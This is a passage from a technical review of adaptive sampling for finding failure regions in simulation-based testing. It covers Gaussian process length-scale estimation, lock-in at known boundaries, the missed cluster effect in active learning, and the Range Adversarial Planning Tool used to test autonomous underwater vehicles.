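| Results minus prior mean | Estimated length-scale | Estimated $s$ |
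|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | shortest allowed | 0.50 |

Suppose the true length-scale is 0.1, so that results from tests 0.3 apart are practically independent. The estimated length-scale is then above 0.32 in about 28% of cases and equals the shortest allowed value in about half. With few tests, the estimate can be far off in either direction by chance.

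The likelihood can also have several peaks, so an optimizer that starts from a poor point may stop at the wrong peak. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026), which deals with searches on molecular energy surfaces, calls good starting values critical for this reason. It sets the starting value of $s$ to about 22% of the range of the results. If the results so far run from −0.5 to 2.5, $s$ starts at 0.67, already below the 0.77 that the straddle rule needs in the constructed case. The optimizer can still change this value, but only if another value gives the results a higher likelihood.

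### Plateaus, clusters and jumps

More tests don't help much if they all land on a plateau of success, because the nearly equal results lead to a long length-scale and a small variance, as in the first row of the table. Jones gives an extreme example, a sine wave sampled only at its crests. Every result is 1, so the estimated mean is 1, the estimated variance is 0, and the model predicts 1 everywhere with no uncertainty. In a boundary search with a threshold of 0, this model would classify every scenario as a pass, although half of them fail.

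A less extreme version can occur after the sampler has found a boundary. The common kernels are stationary, so they assume the function varies at a similar rate throughout the test space. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) gives the example of a function that is almost linear except for one narrow bump. The tests on the smooth part determine the length-scale for the whole space. The estimate is much too long, and the true function falls outside the model's confidence intervals. A performance measure that changes slowly over most scenarios and drops sharply in a small failure region has the same shape.

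Clustering at one boundary can also lengthen the length-scale. Tests along a boundary all have results close to the threshold. Suppose the boundary runs almost parallel to the axis of one parameter. The tests along it then differ in that parameter but hardly in their results, so a model with a separate length-scale for each parameter may give this one a very long length-scale. The model then assigns a low standard deviation to another failure region that differs from the first mainly in this parameter, as if the sampler had already tested there.

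Clustering can also work against lock-in. If the model re-estimates its prior mean as well, tests at the boundary can pull that mean toward the threshold. This lowers the predicted mean in unvisited areas and raises their scores.

A sudden jump in the performance measure shortens the length-scale, because neighbouring tests on either side of the jump have very different results. Mullins and colleagues' underwater missions contain such jumps between avoidance and collision. Noise has the same effect if the model has no separate term for it, because the model then fits random differences between results as real variation.

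If the length-scale is too short, most of the test space looks equally uncertain, so variance sampling spreads its tests almost evenly and gains little from earlier results. The straddle rule may still place many tests around a known failure, because each result reduces uncertainty only slightly around it. But in the constructed case, the score in the unvisited area stays at 0.46, so the short length-scale does not make the lock-in permanent.

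### Initial designs that hide short distances

The choice of initial tests affects the length-scale estimate before adaptive sampling begins. In *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018) argue that evenly spread designs raise the estimate because they contain no pairs of tests close together. If the closest pair is 0.3 apart, the design provides no direct evidence about how much the function changes over a distance of 0.1.

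They tested this in simulations with two to six parameters. For each of thirty true length-scales, they generated 1,000 designs of each type, drew results from a Gaussian process with that length-scale, and estimated the length-scale from those results by maximum likelihood. The designs had 8 tests for two parameters and 128 for six. In the notation used here, the true length-scales for two parameters ranged from about 0.22 to 0.84.

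With two to five parameters, random designs and Latin hypercubes gave better estimates than *maximin* designs, which place tests so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. With six parameters, maximin designs gave the better estimates. They push tests into the corners of the space, and in higher dimensions the distances between corners vary more, which happens to improve the estimates. Random designs also occasionally gave very poor results. For one true length-scale with four parameters, the logarithm of their error was 10.9 standardized units above the trend. One Latin hypercube result with six parameters was 17.4 units above it.

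Zhang and colleagues then built designs around a chosen mix of short and long distances between tests. These gave better length-scale estimates than the common designs, and a hybrid with the Latin hypercube kept some of the hypercube's even coverage. The simulations fitted each function with the same kind of Gaussian process that generated it, so they measure only the error due to the positions of the tests. A function with a narrow failure region on a wide plateau would add the error that Berkenkamp and colleagues describe.

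The adaptive stage can make a bad length-scale estimate worse. Zhang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which the sampler's choices reinforce the parameter values that produced them. In a boundary search, a length-scale that is too long keeps tests at the known boundary. Those tests provide no information about how quickly the function changes elsewhere, so the next estimate may be just as long.

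### What optimization theory shows

Most theory about this feedback concerns optimization, which seeks a function's lowest or highest value. A common rule is *expected improvement*, which picks the test that should beat the best result so far by the largest average amount. Boundary search scores tests differently but uses the same surrogate model and parameter estimates.

Jones calls this approach "two-stage" because the sampler first estimates the parameters and then treats them as true. He shows the danger with a one-dimensional function whose first samples make it look smooth and almost quadratic, so the estimated standard errors are far too small. A sampler that minimizes the predicted value minus five standard errors never returns to the interval containing the true minimum, because even a multiplier of 5 doesn't compensate for the poor estimate. The straddle rule is similar in that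 it also uses a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Expected improvement does find the minimum, but only after a nearly exhaustive search around the best of the first samples.

*Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) proves that expected improvement may never find the minimum if the sampler keeps estimating the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood. On some smooth functions, it stays a fixed amount above the minimum forever, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. If the parameters are fixed, expected improvement converges for any function that is smooth enough for the kernel.

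The proof starts with a function that is 0 over part of the space and 1 on a plateau that the initial design probably misses. The sampler looks for low values, so it has little reason to test the plateau, and the variance it estimates shrinks as tests accumulate. Bull shows that the sampler can test the plateau only a finite number of times, so it probably never tests some small patch there. He then changes the function only inside that patch, adding a dip that contains the new minimum. The sampler's results are the same as before, so it never finds the dip.

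The variance shrinks because the formula for $\hat{s}^2$ divides by $n$. For functions that are smooth enough for the kernel, the numerator stays below a fixed limit, so the estimate of $s$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The same can happen in boundary search, even when the length-scale is correct throughout. Suppose that in the constructed case the estimate is 1 after 30 tests and the numerator has stopped growing. After 52 tests the estimate is below 0.77, and the straddle score far from any test turns negative.

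Even rules like expected feasibility may lose their protection in this way. As the estimate of $s$ falls, the gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the score in the unvisited area falls exponentially with the number of tests. With a kernel of finite smoothness, the uncertainty along the known boundary falls only as a power of $n$, so the boundary can keep the higher score. Bull's theorem covers expected improvement, not these rules, and excludes the squared-exponential kernel, but its proof uses the same contrast between exponential and power-law decay.

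Missing a region matters more in boundary search than in optimization, where finding one of two equally good minima is enough. A tester who finds only one of two failure regions has a wrong map and a wrong failure probability.

Bull's first remedy, leaving out the division by $n$, restores convergence. In the example, the estimate of $s$ after 30 tests would be 5.5 instead of 1. The gap would be only 0.27, so a straddle sampler would explore almost as evenly as variance sampling. He also considers choosing a small share of the tests at random. If 10% of 200 tests are random, a failure region that fills 5% of the test space has about a 63% chance of receiving at least one of them, regardless of the length-scale or the scoring rule.

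### Shrinking the length-scale over time

Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm handles an overlong length-scale by dividing it by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. It also increases the multiplier on the standard deviation. As a result, the model allows increasingly irregular functions, and its uncertainty rises again in areas where it had become low. They prove that the algorithm finds the optimum even when the initial length-scale is wrong.

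One schedule that satisfies their conditions divides the length-scale by the natural logarithm of the round number. In the constructed case, a length-scale of 0.5 would fall below 0.32 in the fifth round and reach 0.09 by round 200. The unvisited area would then regain its straddle score of about 0.46. But a shorter length-scale can't raise the standard deviation above $s$. If the gap is 2.5, the straddle score stays at −0.54 or below, and the sampler leaves the boundary it is refining only if the multiplier also rises.

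The division can also be combined with ordinary estimation in two ways. One version caps each estimated length-scale at a limit that falls over time. This affects the longest length-scales first, which is useful if the model has wrongly treated a parameter as unimportant, but wasteful if the parameter really is unimportant. The other version divides all the estimated length-scales by the same factor.

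Exploring this way takes many tests. With a squared-exponential kernel, halving every length-scale multiplies the worst-case amount of information left to collect by about 4 for two parameters and 64 for six. The schedule must therefore shrink the length-scales fast enough to affect the search before the tests run out, but slowly enough to leave tests for refining the boundaries.

### Would averaging or fixing the parameters be enough?

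The sampler could avoid relying on a single estimate by averaging predictions over many parameter values, weighted by how well they agree with the data and a prior distribution. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes this fully Bayesian treatment, which includes uncertainty about the parameters in the uncertainty of the predictions.

If the average in the constructed case covers length-scales of 0.1 and 0.5, the combined standard deviation exceeds 0.77 only when the shorter length-scale has a weight above about 41%. Averaging therefore helps when the data don't settle which length-scale is right, but not when they favour the wrong one, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' example with the bump. Their prior distribution favoured short length-scales, but after the tests most of the weight lay on values much longer than the true one, and even the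 averaged confidence intervals missed the true function. They attribute the failure to the kernel's assumption of a constant rate of change, which averaging over length-scales does not remove.

Another approach keeps several candidate length-scales and fits the model with one of them in each round. In *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024), the algorithm uses short length-scales less often than long ones and drops candidates that perform poorly. For a boundary search, even an occasional round with a short length-scale could give the unvisited area the highest score. The rule for dropping candidates doesn't carry over as easily, because it compares each candidate's average result. In optimization a higher result is better, but a boundary search has no comparable measure of success until someone knows where the boundaries are.

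Fixing the parameters in advance breaks the feedback loop. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) notes that its convergence results still hold if the sampler estimates the parameters from a first batch of tests and then keeps them fixed. For the straddle rule, however, this would also make a bad first estimate permanent. In the constructed case, fixing the length-scale at 0.5 permanently rules out the second region.

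Engineers who know the system well could choose the values themselves, or at least set an upper limit. A limit of 0.3 on the length-scale would keep the straddle score in the constructed case just above zero, if the estimate of $s$ is right. Zhang and colleagues consider such knowledge rare in practice. Bull notes more generally that a function can look smooth in every test so far and still have a spike elsewhere.

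Even a fixed kernel that matches the function perfectly can lead a sampler to cluster its tests around one point. In *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, Yarotsky (2011) used the squared-exponential kernel to minimize an upside-down copy of that kernel. The first test was at the minimum, at position 0. The next four were at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23 and −0.1, and after that the tests closed in on 0 so quickly that the tenth was about $10^{-43}$ away. The search would have missed any dip in the gaps between the early tests.

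This happens because the squared-exponential kernel assumes extreme smoothness. In one dimension, infinitely many tests in a tiny interval would determine the function everywhere, so the standard deviation goes to zero even far from any test. Tests on a known boundary therefore slightly lower the uncertainty far away, but the effect is negligible with a short length-scale and a few hundred tests. Yarotsky recommends rougher kernels, such as the Matérn family, and notes that real budgets may be too small for the problem to appear.

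Jones prefers to avoid the separate estimation step. His "one-stage" method assumes that the function reaches a target value at some untested point, re-estimates the parameters under that assumption, and measures how well the data fit. It then evaluates the function at the point where the assumption is most credible. On his deceptive function, the method got near the minimum in 12 evaluations when the target was known. In boundary search the target is always known, because it is the pass threshold. But the most credible points would usually lie on the boundary the sampler has already found, so the method would also need a rule for searching elsewhere.

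*ALABI* (2026), on active learning for Bayesian inference, recommends some quick checks for a tester using ordinary estimates. The tester should check that the estimated length-scales are not at the edge of their allowed range, as they were in about half of the cases in the two-test example. The tester should also run the sampler in batches of 50 to 100 rounds and measure the prediction error again after each batch, because the settings that fit best at the start don't always stay the best. Measuring that error on separate tests can reveal a missed failure region, but only if some of those tests fall inside it.

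## How the first random tests decide which boundary is found

A sampler can't refine a failure boundary until it has some evidence of a failure. In most campaigns that evidence first comes from the initial design, so luck strongly influences which boundary the sampler finds first. The scoring rule and the length-scale then determine how long the sampler keeps refining that boundary.

### The chance of missing a region

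If a failure region fills a share $v$ of the test space, a random test misses it with probability $1-v$. The chance that $n$ independent random tests all miss it is

$$(1-v)^n.$$

Suppose a system has two separate failure regions, one filling 10% of the test space and the other 1%. With 20 random tests, the chance of missing the large region is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and the chance of missing the small one is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. The chance of missing both, with all 20 tests landing in the remaining 89% of the space, is $0.89^{20}$, or about 0.10. The chance that the tests find the large region and miss the small one is therefore about $0.82 - 0.10 = 0.72$.

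| Regions hit by the first 20 tests | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the large one | 72% |
| Both | 16% |
| Neither | 10% |
| Only the small one | 2% |

If the first random tests miss the small region, the scoring rule can keep the sampler from finding it for the whole campaign. Uncertainty sampling never leaves a known boundary on a continuous test space, so after 200 tests the chance that it has missed the small region is still at least 72%. If the engineers had placed all 200 tests at random, that chance would have been 13%. With a rule that leaves the known boundary at some point, the sampler has another chance to find the small region later.

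The 10% of campaigns that begin without any failure may turn out better. The sampler has no boundary to refine, so it runs the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure. That scenario is often far from earlier tests, so the search spreads out until something fails.

A Latin hypercube is only slightly more likely than independent random tests to hit a failure region that is small in every parameter. If a square region covers a tenth of the range of each of two parameters and its edges line up with the hypercube's slices, 20 tests miss it with a probability of 81%, compared with 82% for independent tests. The hypercube helps much more when failure depends on one parameter alone. A region that covers a tenth of that parameter's range and the full range of the other always contains at least one of the 20 tests.

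These figures count only direct hits, but a near miss can also help. If the performance measure falls gradually toward the failure region, a low passing result nearby lowers the surrogate model's predictions there. Suppose the 1% region is a disc in a unit square, and any test within 0.1 of its edge is enough to attract the sampler. The disc and this margin together cover 7.7% of the square, so the chance that 20 tests all miss drops from 82% to 20%. If the measure jumps suddenly at the boundary, or the simulator returns only pass or fail, near misses don't show that a failure region is close.

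The initial tests are also more likely to miss a failure region when there are more parameters. A region that covers a third of each parameter's range fills 11% of the test space with two parameters, but only 0.14% with six. Under Cole and colleagues' rule of thumb of ten initial tests per parameter, the chance that all of them miss the region rises from 9% to 92%.

### The missed cluster effect

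Researchers in text classification found the same problem with *active learning*, in which an algorithm picks the documents a person should label next. The algorithm often picks those closest to the classifier's *decision boundary*, which separates the documents it predicts to be relevant from the rest. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen warn that this can miss entire clusters of relevant documents, so the finished classifier finds only some of the relevant documents.

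Later papers trace the name "missed cluster effect" to *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006), which is about deciding whether a classifier is good enough to use. Active learning makes this harder because the labelled documents are a biased sample, and the paper gives evidence that no general and efficient method removes the bias. A tester has the same difficulty with a sampler's results.

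*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which the data lie on a line in four groups. From left to right, the groups hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points. The first group is negative, and the second and fourth are positive. The third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half. The classifier is a single threshold that labels everything to its right as positive.

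The first random labels often come only from the two large groups. The threshold then starts between them, inside the third group, and the algorithm labels the nearest point. Every later pick also falls in the third group. The threshold settles in the middle of that group and misclassifies the whole second group, which is 5% of the data. A threshold to the left of the second group would misclassify only 2.5%, but the algorithm never finds it, even with infinitely many labels. Ten random labels have a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of missing the second group.

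Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) show in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* that lock-in doesn't have to be permanent, using a program that marks names in text. They built a collection of 13,804 sentences, of which 41% mention a type of cancer, 7% mention a person, and none mention both. By the formula above, 20 random sentences have about a 23% chance of containing no person. They simulated an unlucky start with 20 sentences that mentioned neither a person nor a type of cancer.

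The algorithm then concentrated on cancer terms and ignored people's names. This lasted for almost 30,000 tokens (words or punctuation marks) when it picked whole sentences, and for more than 4,000 when it picked single tokens. The classifier labeled people's names wrongly but with high confidence, so the algorithm did not request labels for them. If the researchers had stopped before this phase ended, their classifier would have handled cancer terms reasonably well but would not have learned people's names.

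The algorithm discovered the class of person names by accident, when it occasionally mistook a name for a possible cancer term and selected it for labeling. The label lowered its confidence about similar names, so it selected more of them and learned the class quickly. Tomanek and colleagues note that such accidents become very unlikely when a class is extremely rare.

In ordinary biomedical text, picking whole sentences largely prevented the problem. About 26% of sentences that mentioned the common class also mentioned the rare one, so the algorithm received examples of both. The problem still occurred when the algorithm picked single tokens. Running a simulation that gives one result per scenario is closer to picking single tokens, because a test at the northern boundary does not also test the south.

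### Why different starts end in different places

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain why the first labels can matter so much. Training a linear classifier usually means minimizing a smooth penalty with a single lowest point, so with enough labeled points chosen at random, the classifier approaches the same solution from any start. Uncertainty sampling uses the same penalty, but its choice of points moves the classifier toward a lower error rate instead.

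Let $\theta$ be the classifier's parameters, $\ell$ the penalty, and $z_t$ the newly labelled point. Retraining with that point changes the parameters by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - P_t^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_t,\theta_{t-1}),$$

where the matrix $P_t$ scales the step. If the algorithm labels only points close to the decision boundary, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(z,\theta)] = \eta\,\nabla Z_r(\theta),$$

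where $\eta$ is positive and $Z_r$ is a slightly smoothed version of the error rate. On average, each retraining step therefore moves the classifier roughly downhill on the error rate, provided that regularization keeps the steps small.

A small shift of the decision boundary changes predictions only for points right beside it. Labels there show which shift would reduce the error, but they provide no information about a distant misclassified cluster, because a small shift doesn't change how much that cluster adds to the error. In the underwater vehicle example, tests along the northern boundary can improve the estimate of that boundary while the error from the missed southern region stays the same.

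The error rate can have several local minima, where any small shift of the boundary increases the error. Mussmann and Liang built a two-dimensional example with four clusters and four such minima. At each minimum, the classifier mislabels one cluster, with an error rate of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They started each run with one labelled point from each class. Uncertainty sampling ended at any of the four minima, depending on those two points, while random sampling ended at an error of about 20%.

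They also ran uncertainty sampling on 22 real datasets with 13 starting sample sizes, from 2 points to 7,000, and repeated each combination ten times. Both the average error and the spread between runs fell considerably as the starting sample grew. On most of the datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling for most starting sizes.

Part of the problem in these experiments is that the classifier can only draw a straight line, which can't enclose two separate regions. In failure-boundary search, by contrast, a Gaussian process can represent both regions once the sampler has tested near both.

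### When the bias does no harm

Biased sampling can also produce a better classifier. In the four-cluster example, the luckiest starts led to half the error of random sampling. Mussmann and Liang also cite a 1994 text experiment in which, for six of ten categories, 999 actively chosen examples gave better average results than the full set of 319,463.

The broadest evidence that the bias can be harmless comes from Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million texts and compared FastText.zip, a fast neural text classifier, with naive Bayes, a simpler statistical model.

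To see how much the initial sample mattered, they measured how many of the texts picked in one run were also picked in another. FastText runs involve some randomness even with the same initial sample, so the overlap between runs with different initial samples should be compared with the overlap between runs that share one.

| Share of picked texts in common | FastText | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
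| Same initial sample | 44–81% | 100% |
| Different initial samples | 43–80% | 14–90% |

Changing the initial sample lowered the overlap between FastText's selections by at most about 6 percentage points on any dataset, but it sometimes changed most of what naive Bayes selected. FastText also picked texts that were well balanced between classes and useful for training a larger model. Trained on 20% of one news dataset, that model reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 95.0% when trained on the full dataset.

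The conditions in this study differ greatly from those in a search for rare failures. In each of the eight datasets, all classes are equally common. No dataset has more than 14 classes, so every class makes up at least about 7% of the texts in its dataset. Each round of labelling added at least 600 texts. A random sample of 600 would almost never miss a class that common, but it would have a 55% chance of missing a failure region that fills 0.1% of the test space. Prabhu and colleagues also exclude settings in which new classes or new kinds of data appear over time.

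Their measures could also fail to show that a cluster was missed. A sample can be balanced between classes and still leave out a small group within one class. Two runs can pick largely the same texts because both missed the same group.

Whether the bias does harm also depends on the model. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) shows an example in which biased sampling does no damage if the model can represent the true relationship, because the model's structure correctly constrains predictions where there are no data. If the model can't represent it, the same bias makes predictions much worse. A Gaussian process with the right length-scale therefore gives some protection, but less when a narrow failure region lies on a wide plateau.

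*On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar dependence in structural health monitoring, where sensor data help engineers decide when to repair a structure. Biased sampling eventually led to worse repair decisions when the classifier modelled how the data in each class are distributed. Classifiers that model only the differences between classes were much more robust. But in the paper's synthetic dataset, the structure goes through all four damage states six times, so the algorithm repeatedly receives data from each. A sampler that chooses its own simulations has no such stream to lead it to the second failure region.

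### Choosing a better start

*Cold-start* active learning begins without any labels. In *DEUCE*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid random starting samples because their quality varies so much. They use a pretrained language model to represent the meaning of each text and guess its class. The algorithm links texts that are similar in meaning or predicted class, then picks texts that lie far apart in the resulting network. It does this from several starting points and keeps the set with the highest total uncertainty. *DEUCE* reports better results than earlier methods on six text datasets.

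Testers can already spread their first simulations evenly across test conditions, but to spread them across different outcomes, they would have to predict those outcomes before the first test. A simulator that needs less compute, or results from an earlier version of the vehicle, could supply these predictions. Either would help only if it also showed signs of the rare failure.

Dasgupta and Hsu sort the unlabelled data into a tree of clusters. Their algorithm labels random points from these clusters, splits mixed clusters further, and samples less from those that appear to contain only one class. On a dataset of 43,500 examples, where the rarest of seven classes made up 0.014%, it needed 880 labels to find every class, while random sampling needed more than 8,000. But this advantage depends on clusters in the unlabelled data, and test scenarios spread evenly over each parameter's range have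 none.

Another option is to start with failures that engineers already know about. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) examines this kind of start for rare documents, which random sampling would need too many labels to find. Every shortcut for finding the first examples favours some kinds over others, and the first classifier may then give low scores to the missing kinds. The person searching doesn't know which kinds are missing, so they can't correct the bias directly. In the vehicle example, starting with a known collision in a northward current guarantees that the sampler finds the northern boundary, but not any other.

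If the first tests miss a boundary, the sampler may still find it, depending on how it picks later tests. *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020) warns that picking too many points near known boundaries can leave a misclassified region undetected indefinitely, so its method also adds well-spaced exploratory points. These can still miss a small region, but the sampler no longer relies entirely on its first tests.

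### Repeating the search with new seeds

Engineers can also repeat the campaign with a new *seed*, the number that determines the random choices, so that each campaign has a different initial design. If the sampler never leaves the first boundary it finds, only the initial tests can find another. The table assumes 20 initial tests per campaign and counts only direct hits by those tests.

| Campaigns | Initial tests in total | All miss a 1% region | All miss a 0.1% region |
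|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 5 | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 15 | 300 | 5% | 74% |

Fifteen campaigns of 200 tests take 3,000 simulations. A single campaign with 300 initial tests and 180 adaptive ones has the same 5% chance of missing the 1% region in its initial tests, but takes only 480 simulations. If the scoring rule directs tests away from the known boundary, the repeated campaigns have more chances to find the region after their initial tests.

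Repeated campaigns are most informative when they find different boundaries. If one campaign finds only the northern boundary and another finds the southern one, the first has missed a region. The engineers can then fit one surrogate model to the results of both and continue from there.

Agreement between campaigns is much weaker evidence. Suppose ten campaigns all find the same region, and none of their combined 200 initial tests fail anywhere else. Those tests would have had about a 95% chance of hitting a second region that fills 1.5% of the space, but only about an 18% chance of hitting one that fills 0.1%. The 1,800 adaptive tests hardly change this if they all lie along the same boundary. The campaigns may also share a fault that a new seed doesn't change, such as a scoring rule that never selects tests away from a known boundary or a kernel that assumes too much smoothness.

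Engineers also can't tell from a new seed whether lock-in is temporary or permanent. But once another campaign has found the second region, they can rerun the original campaign with a single test added inside that region. If the sampler now maps both boundaries, the missing failure in the initial design was enough to cause the lock-in. If it stays at the first boundary, the scoring rule or the surrogate model is at fault.

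## Tests of underwater vehicles with the Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) applies an adaptive sampler to realistic naval missions. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built it for US military test ranges, which can run only a few live tests of each autonomous vehicle. The tool simulates many missions and recommends a few informative ones to run in the water. Its sampler rarely seems to get stuck at one boundary in the published experiments, even though both of its scoring rules can miss a failure region surrounded by passing tests.

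### From simulated missions to field tests

RAPT treats the vehicle's software as a black box, so engineers don't need a model of how it makes decisions. They choose which parameters to vary and which outcomes to score. Mullins preferred adaptive sampling to global optimization because an optimizer refines solutions in one region without exploring enough of the rest.

The tool works in two phases. In the search phase, the sampler picks scenarios in batches and a computing cluster simulates them. In the boundary identification phase, the tool groups the finished tests by outcome and pairs each test with its nearest neighbour in a different group. Engineers use the closest pairs to see where the boundaries are and what may have caused the change in outcome. In one pair, the vehicle had a shorter time window for transmitting data in one test than in the other. With the shorter window, it left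 for the transmission area earlier, saved fuel and completed its mission, but then had to cross a forbidden area to get home.

RAPT looks for boundaries between any two kinds of outcome, including failure boundaries. It can identify a boundary only if the search phase placed tests nearby, and even then it can overlook the boundary. With 5,000 tests spread evenly over a two-parameter function, Mullins and colleagues found that one version of the identification phase flagged 88% of the tests near true boundaries, while another flagged 33%.

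The main publications date from 2017 to 2019. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, and Mullins's dissertation adds a November 2017 field test at the Navy's range in Keyport, Washington.

Later work extended the approach to surface vessels and to comparisons between software versions. *Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (Stankiewicz and Kobilarov, 2021) looks for conditions in which performance gets worse. *Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance* combines adaptive sampling with clustering to test whether vessels follow international rules for preventing collisions at sea. It finds that conventional tests don't cover the full range of a vessel's behaviour. Uncrewed Systems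 Technology (2023) reports that RAPT was in use, including to test compliance with these rules, and had gained a graphical interface that shows where a software change has improved performance. Johns Hopkins APL has worked on a separate Performance Analysis Toolset, which scores how surface vessels behave in encounters where the collision rules apply.

### The two scoring rules

Neither of RAPT's scoring rules uses a pass threshold. Both look for places where the outcome changes quickly and tests are sparse.

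The *gradient rule* uses a Gaussian process. It multiplies the steepness of the predicted mean by the standard deviation:

$$M(x) = |\nabla\mu(x)|^g\,\sigma(x)^v.$$

The *neighbour rule* doesn't need a Gaussian process. It takes the $k$ tests closest to a candidate and multiplies the variance of their results, $V_k$, by their average distance from the candidate, $D_k$:

$$M(x) = V_k(x)^g\,D_k(x)^v.$$

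The exponents $g$ and $v$ set the balance between refining boundaries and exploring. Both are 1 in the examples below. If the outcomes are categories such as pass and fail, Mullins replaces the variance with the share of neighbour pairs that have different outcomes.

The neighbour rule needs much less computation than the gradient rule. For 3,000 tests with three parameters, it took about 2 seconds instead of 33. Mullins and colleagues call the neighbour rule the best-performing version of the sampler.

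### Why a plateau of success attracts no tests

Suppose the neighbour rule uses ten neighbours and each test either passes or fails. The table gives the scores of four candidates.

| Candidate | Passes and failures among neighbours | Share of pairs that differ | Average distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a known boundary | 5 and 5 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| On the same boundary after many more tests | 5 and 5 | 0.56 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
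| In a sparsely tested area with one known failure | 9 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| In a sparsely tested area with no known failure | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last candidate scores zero no matter how far away its neighbours are. If a small failure region lies between those ten passes, the rule does not favour testing there, whatever positive exponents are used. In the earlier constructed case, some products of two measures prevented permanent lock-in because neither factor reached zero in the unvisited area, but here one factor does.

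A single failure is enough to change this, because the third candidate then scores higher than either candidate on the known boundary. The sampler would quickly test the area around that failure. Whether it finds a second region therefore depends heavily on whether an early test happens to land in it.

With a continuous performance measure, results on a plateau usually differ a little, so the score there stays slightly above zero. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the neighbours are 0.3 away on average, the score is 0.00003. If the measure jumps from 1 to 0 at the known boundary, the score at the boundary stays above 0.00003 until the average distance to neighbours falls to about 0.0001. If the measure instead changes gradually, by 5 per unit of distance, the variance among neighbours shrinks as they get closer, and the sampler leaves once the distance is about 0.013. The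 sampler therefore stays at sharp boundaries much longer. Raising $v$ to 2 would let it leave the sharp boundary at a distance of 0.006.

The gradient rule has the same weakness wherever the predicted mean is flat. In the constructed case, the mean is 1.5 throughout the unvisited area, so the slope and the score are both zero, even though the standard deviation is at its maximum.

The gradient rule can still place tests on a plateau by accident. Mullins sets the Gaussian process's prior mean to zero. If passes score 1, the predicted mean falls from 1 toward 0 in wide gaps between tests, and the rule favors the resulting slopes, although there may be no boundary there. If passes score 0, or if the length-scale is long compared with the gaps, the prediction stays nearly flat and the rule places few tests on the plateau.

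Choosing tests in batches can also end lock-in. Suppose RAPT's random pool has 10,000 candidates and each batch has 1,000 tests. If neighbours disagree in 5% of the test space, about 500 candidates score above zero. The other 500 tests must go to candidates that score zero, which may be anywhere else in the space. As the sampler refines the known boundary, the area of disagreement shrinks, so more of each batch goes elsewhere.

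### Results on functions with known boundaries

Mullins compared the two rules on three artificial functions. *Custom2D* has two parameters and a continuous result, with 11 features such as peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. *Plates2D* also has two parameters, but it gives each point the category of the nearest seed point, which divides the test space into plates with sharp edges. *Plates3D* does the same with three parameters.

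He also ran two existing methods. A *Sobol sequence* spreads tests evenly regardless of their results, so it cannot get stuck refining one boundary. *LOLA-Voronoi* is an adaptive sampler that alternates between steep areas and sparsely tested ones. The table shows how many tests each method needed to cover 90% of the boundaries.

| Method | Custom2D | Plates2D | Plates3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 800 | 1,100 | 26,200 |
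| LOLA-Voronoi | 800 | 960 | no figure |
| Gradient rule | 700 | 600 | 21,300 |
| Neighbour rule | 700 | 500 | 12,100 |

In two dimensions, precision fell once coverage reached 100%, a sign that the sampler had started choosing points away from the boundaries. The batch effect may explain this change, since fewer candidates on the boundaries still had a high score.

The dissertation's figures don't all agree. The table that gives these test counts also puts the neighbour rule's coverage at only 59% after 1,000 tests on both two-dimensional functions, which conflicts with 90% coverage after 500 or 700 tests. Three of the four methods also have nearly identical precision and coverage on Custom2D and Plates2D, which may be a copying error. The neighbour rule has the highest precision and coverage in every version of the results, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

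Plates2D is also a fairly easy test for lock-in. Its plates share edges that meet at corners, so a sampler that follows one boundary can often reach the next without crossing a plateau. On Custom2D, which is closer to a system with separate failure regions, the adaptive rules needed only 100 fewer tests than the Sobol sequence. A sampler that covers 90% of Custom2D could still miss a small feature entirely.

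With three parameters, the neighbour rule needed more than 10,000 tests for 90% coverage, in line with the rapid growth in boundary size described earlier. Mullins writes that the other methods reached only about half of that coverage. This shortfall is not clear evidence of lock-in, because those methods include the Sobol sequence, which does not adapt to results. The gradient rule eventually reached 90% too, after 21,300 tests, so if it stayed too long at some boundaries, it later left them.

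### Closer to the boundary, but less of it

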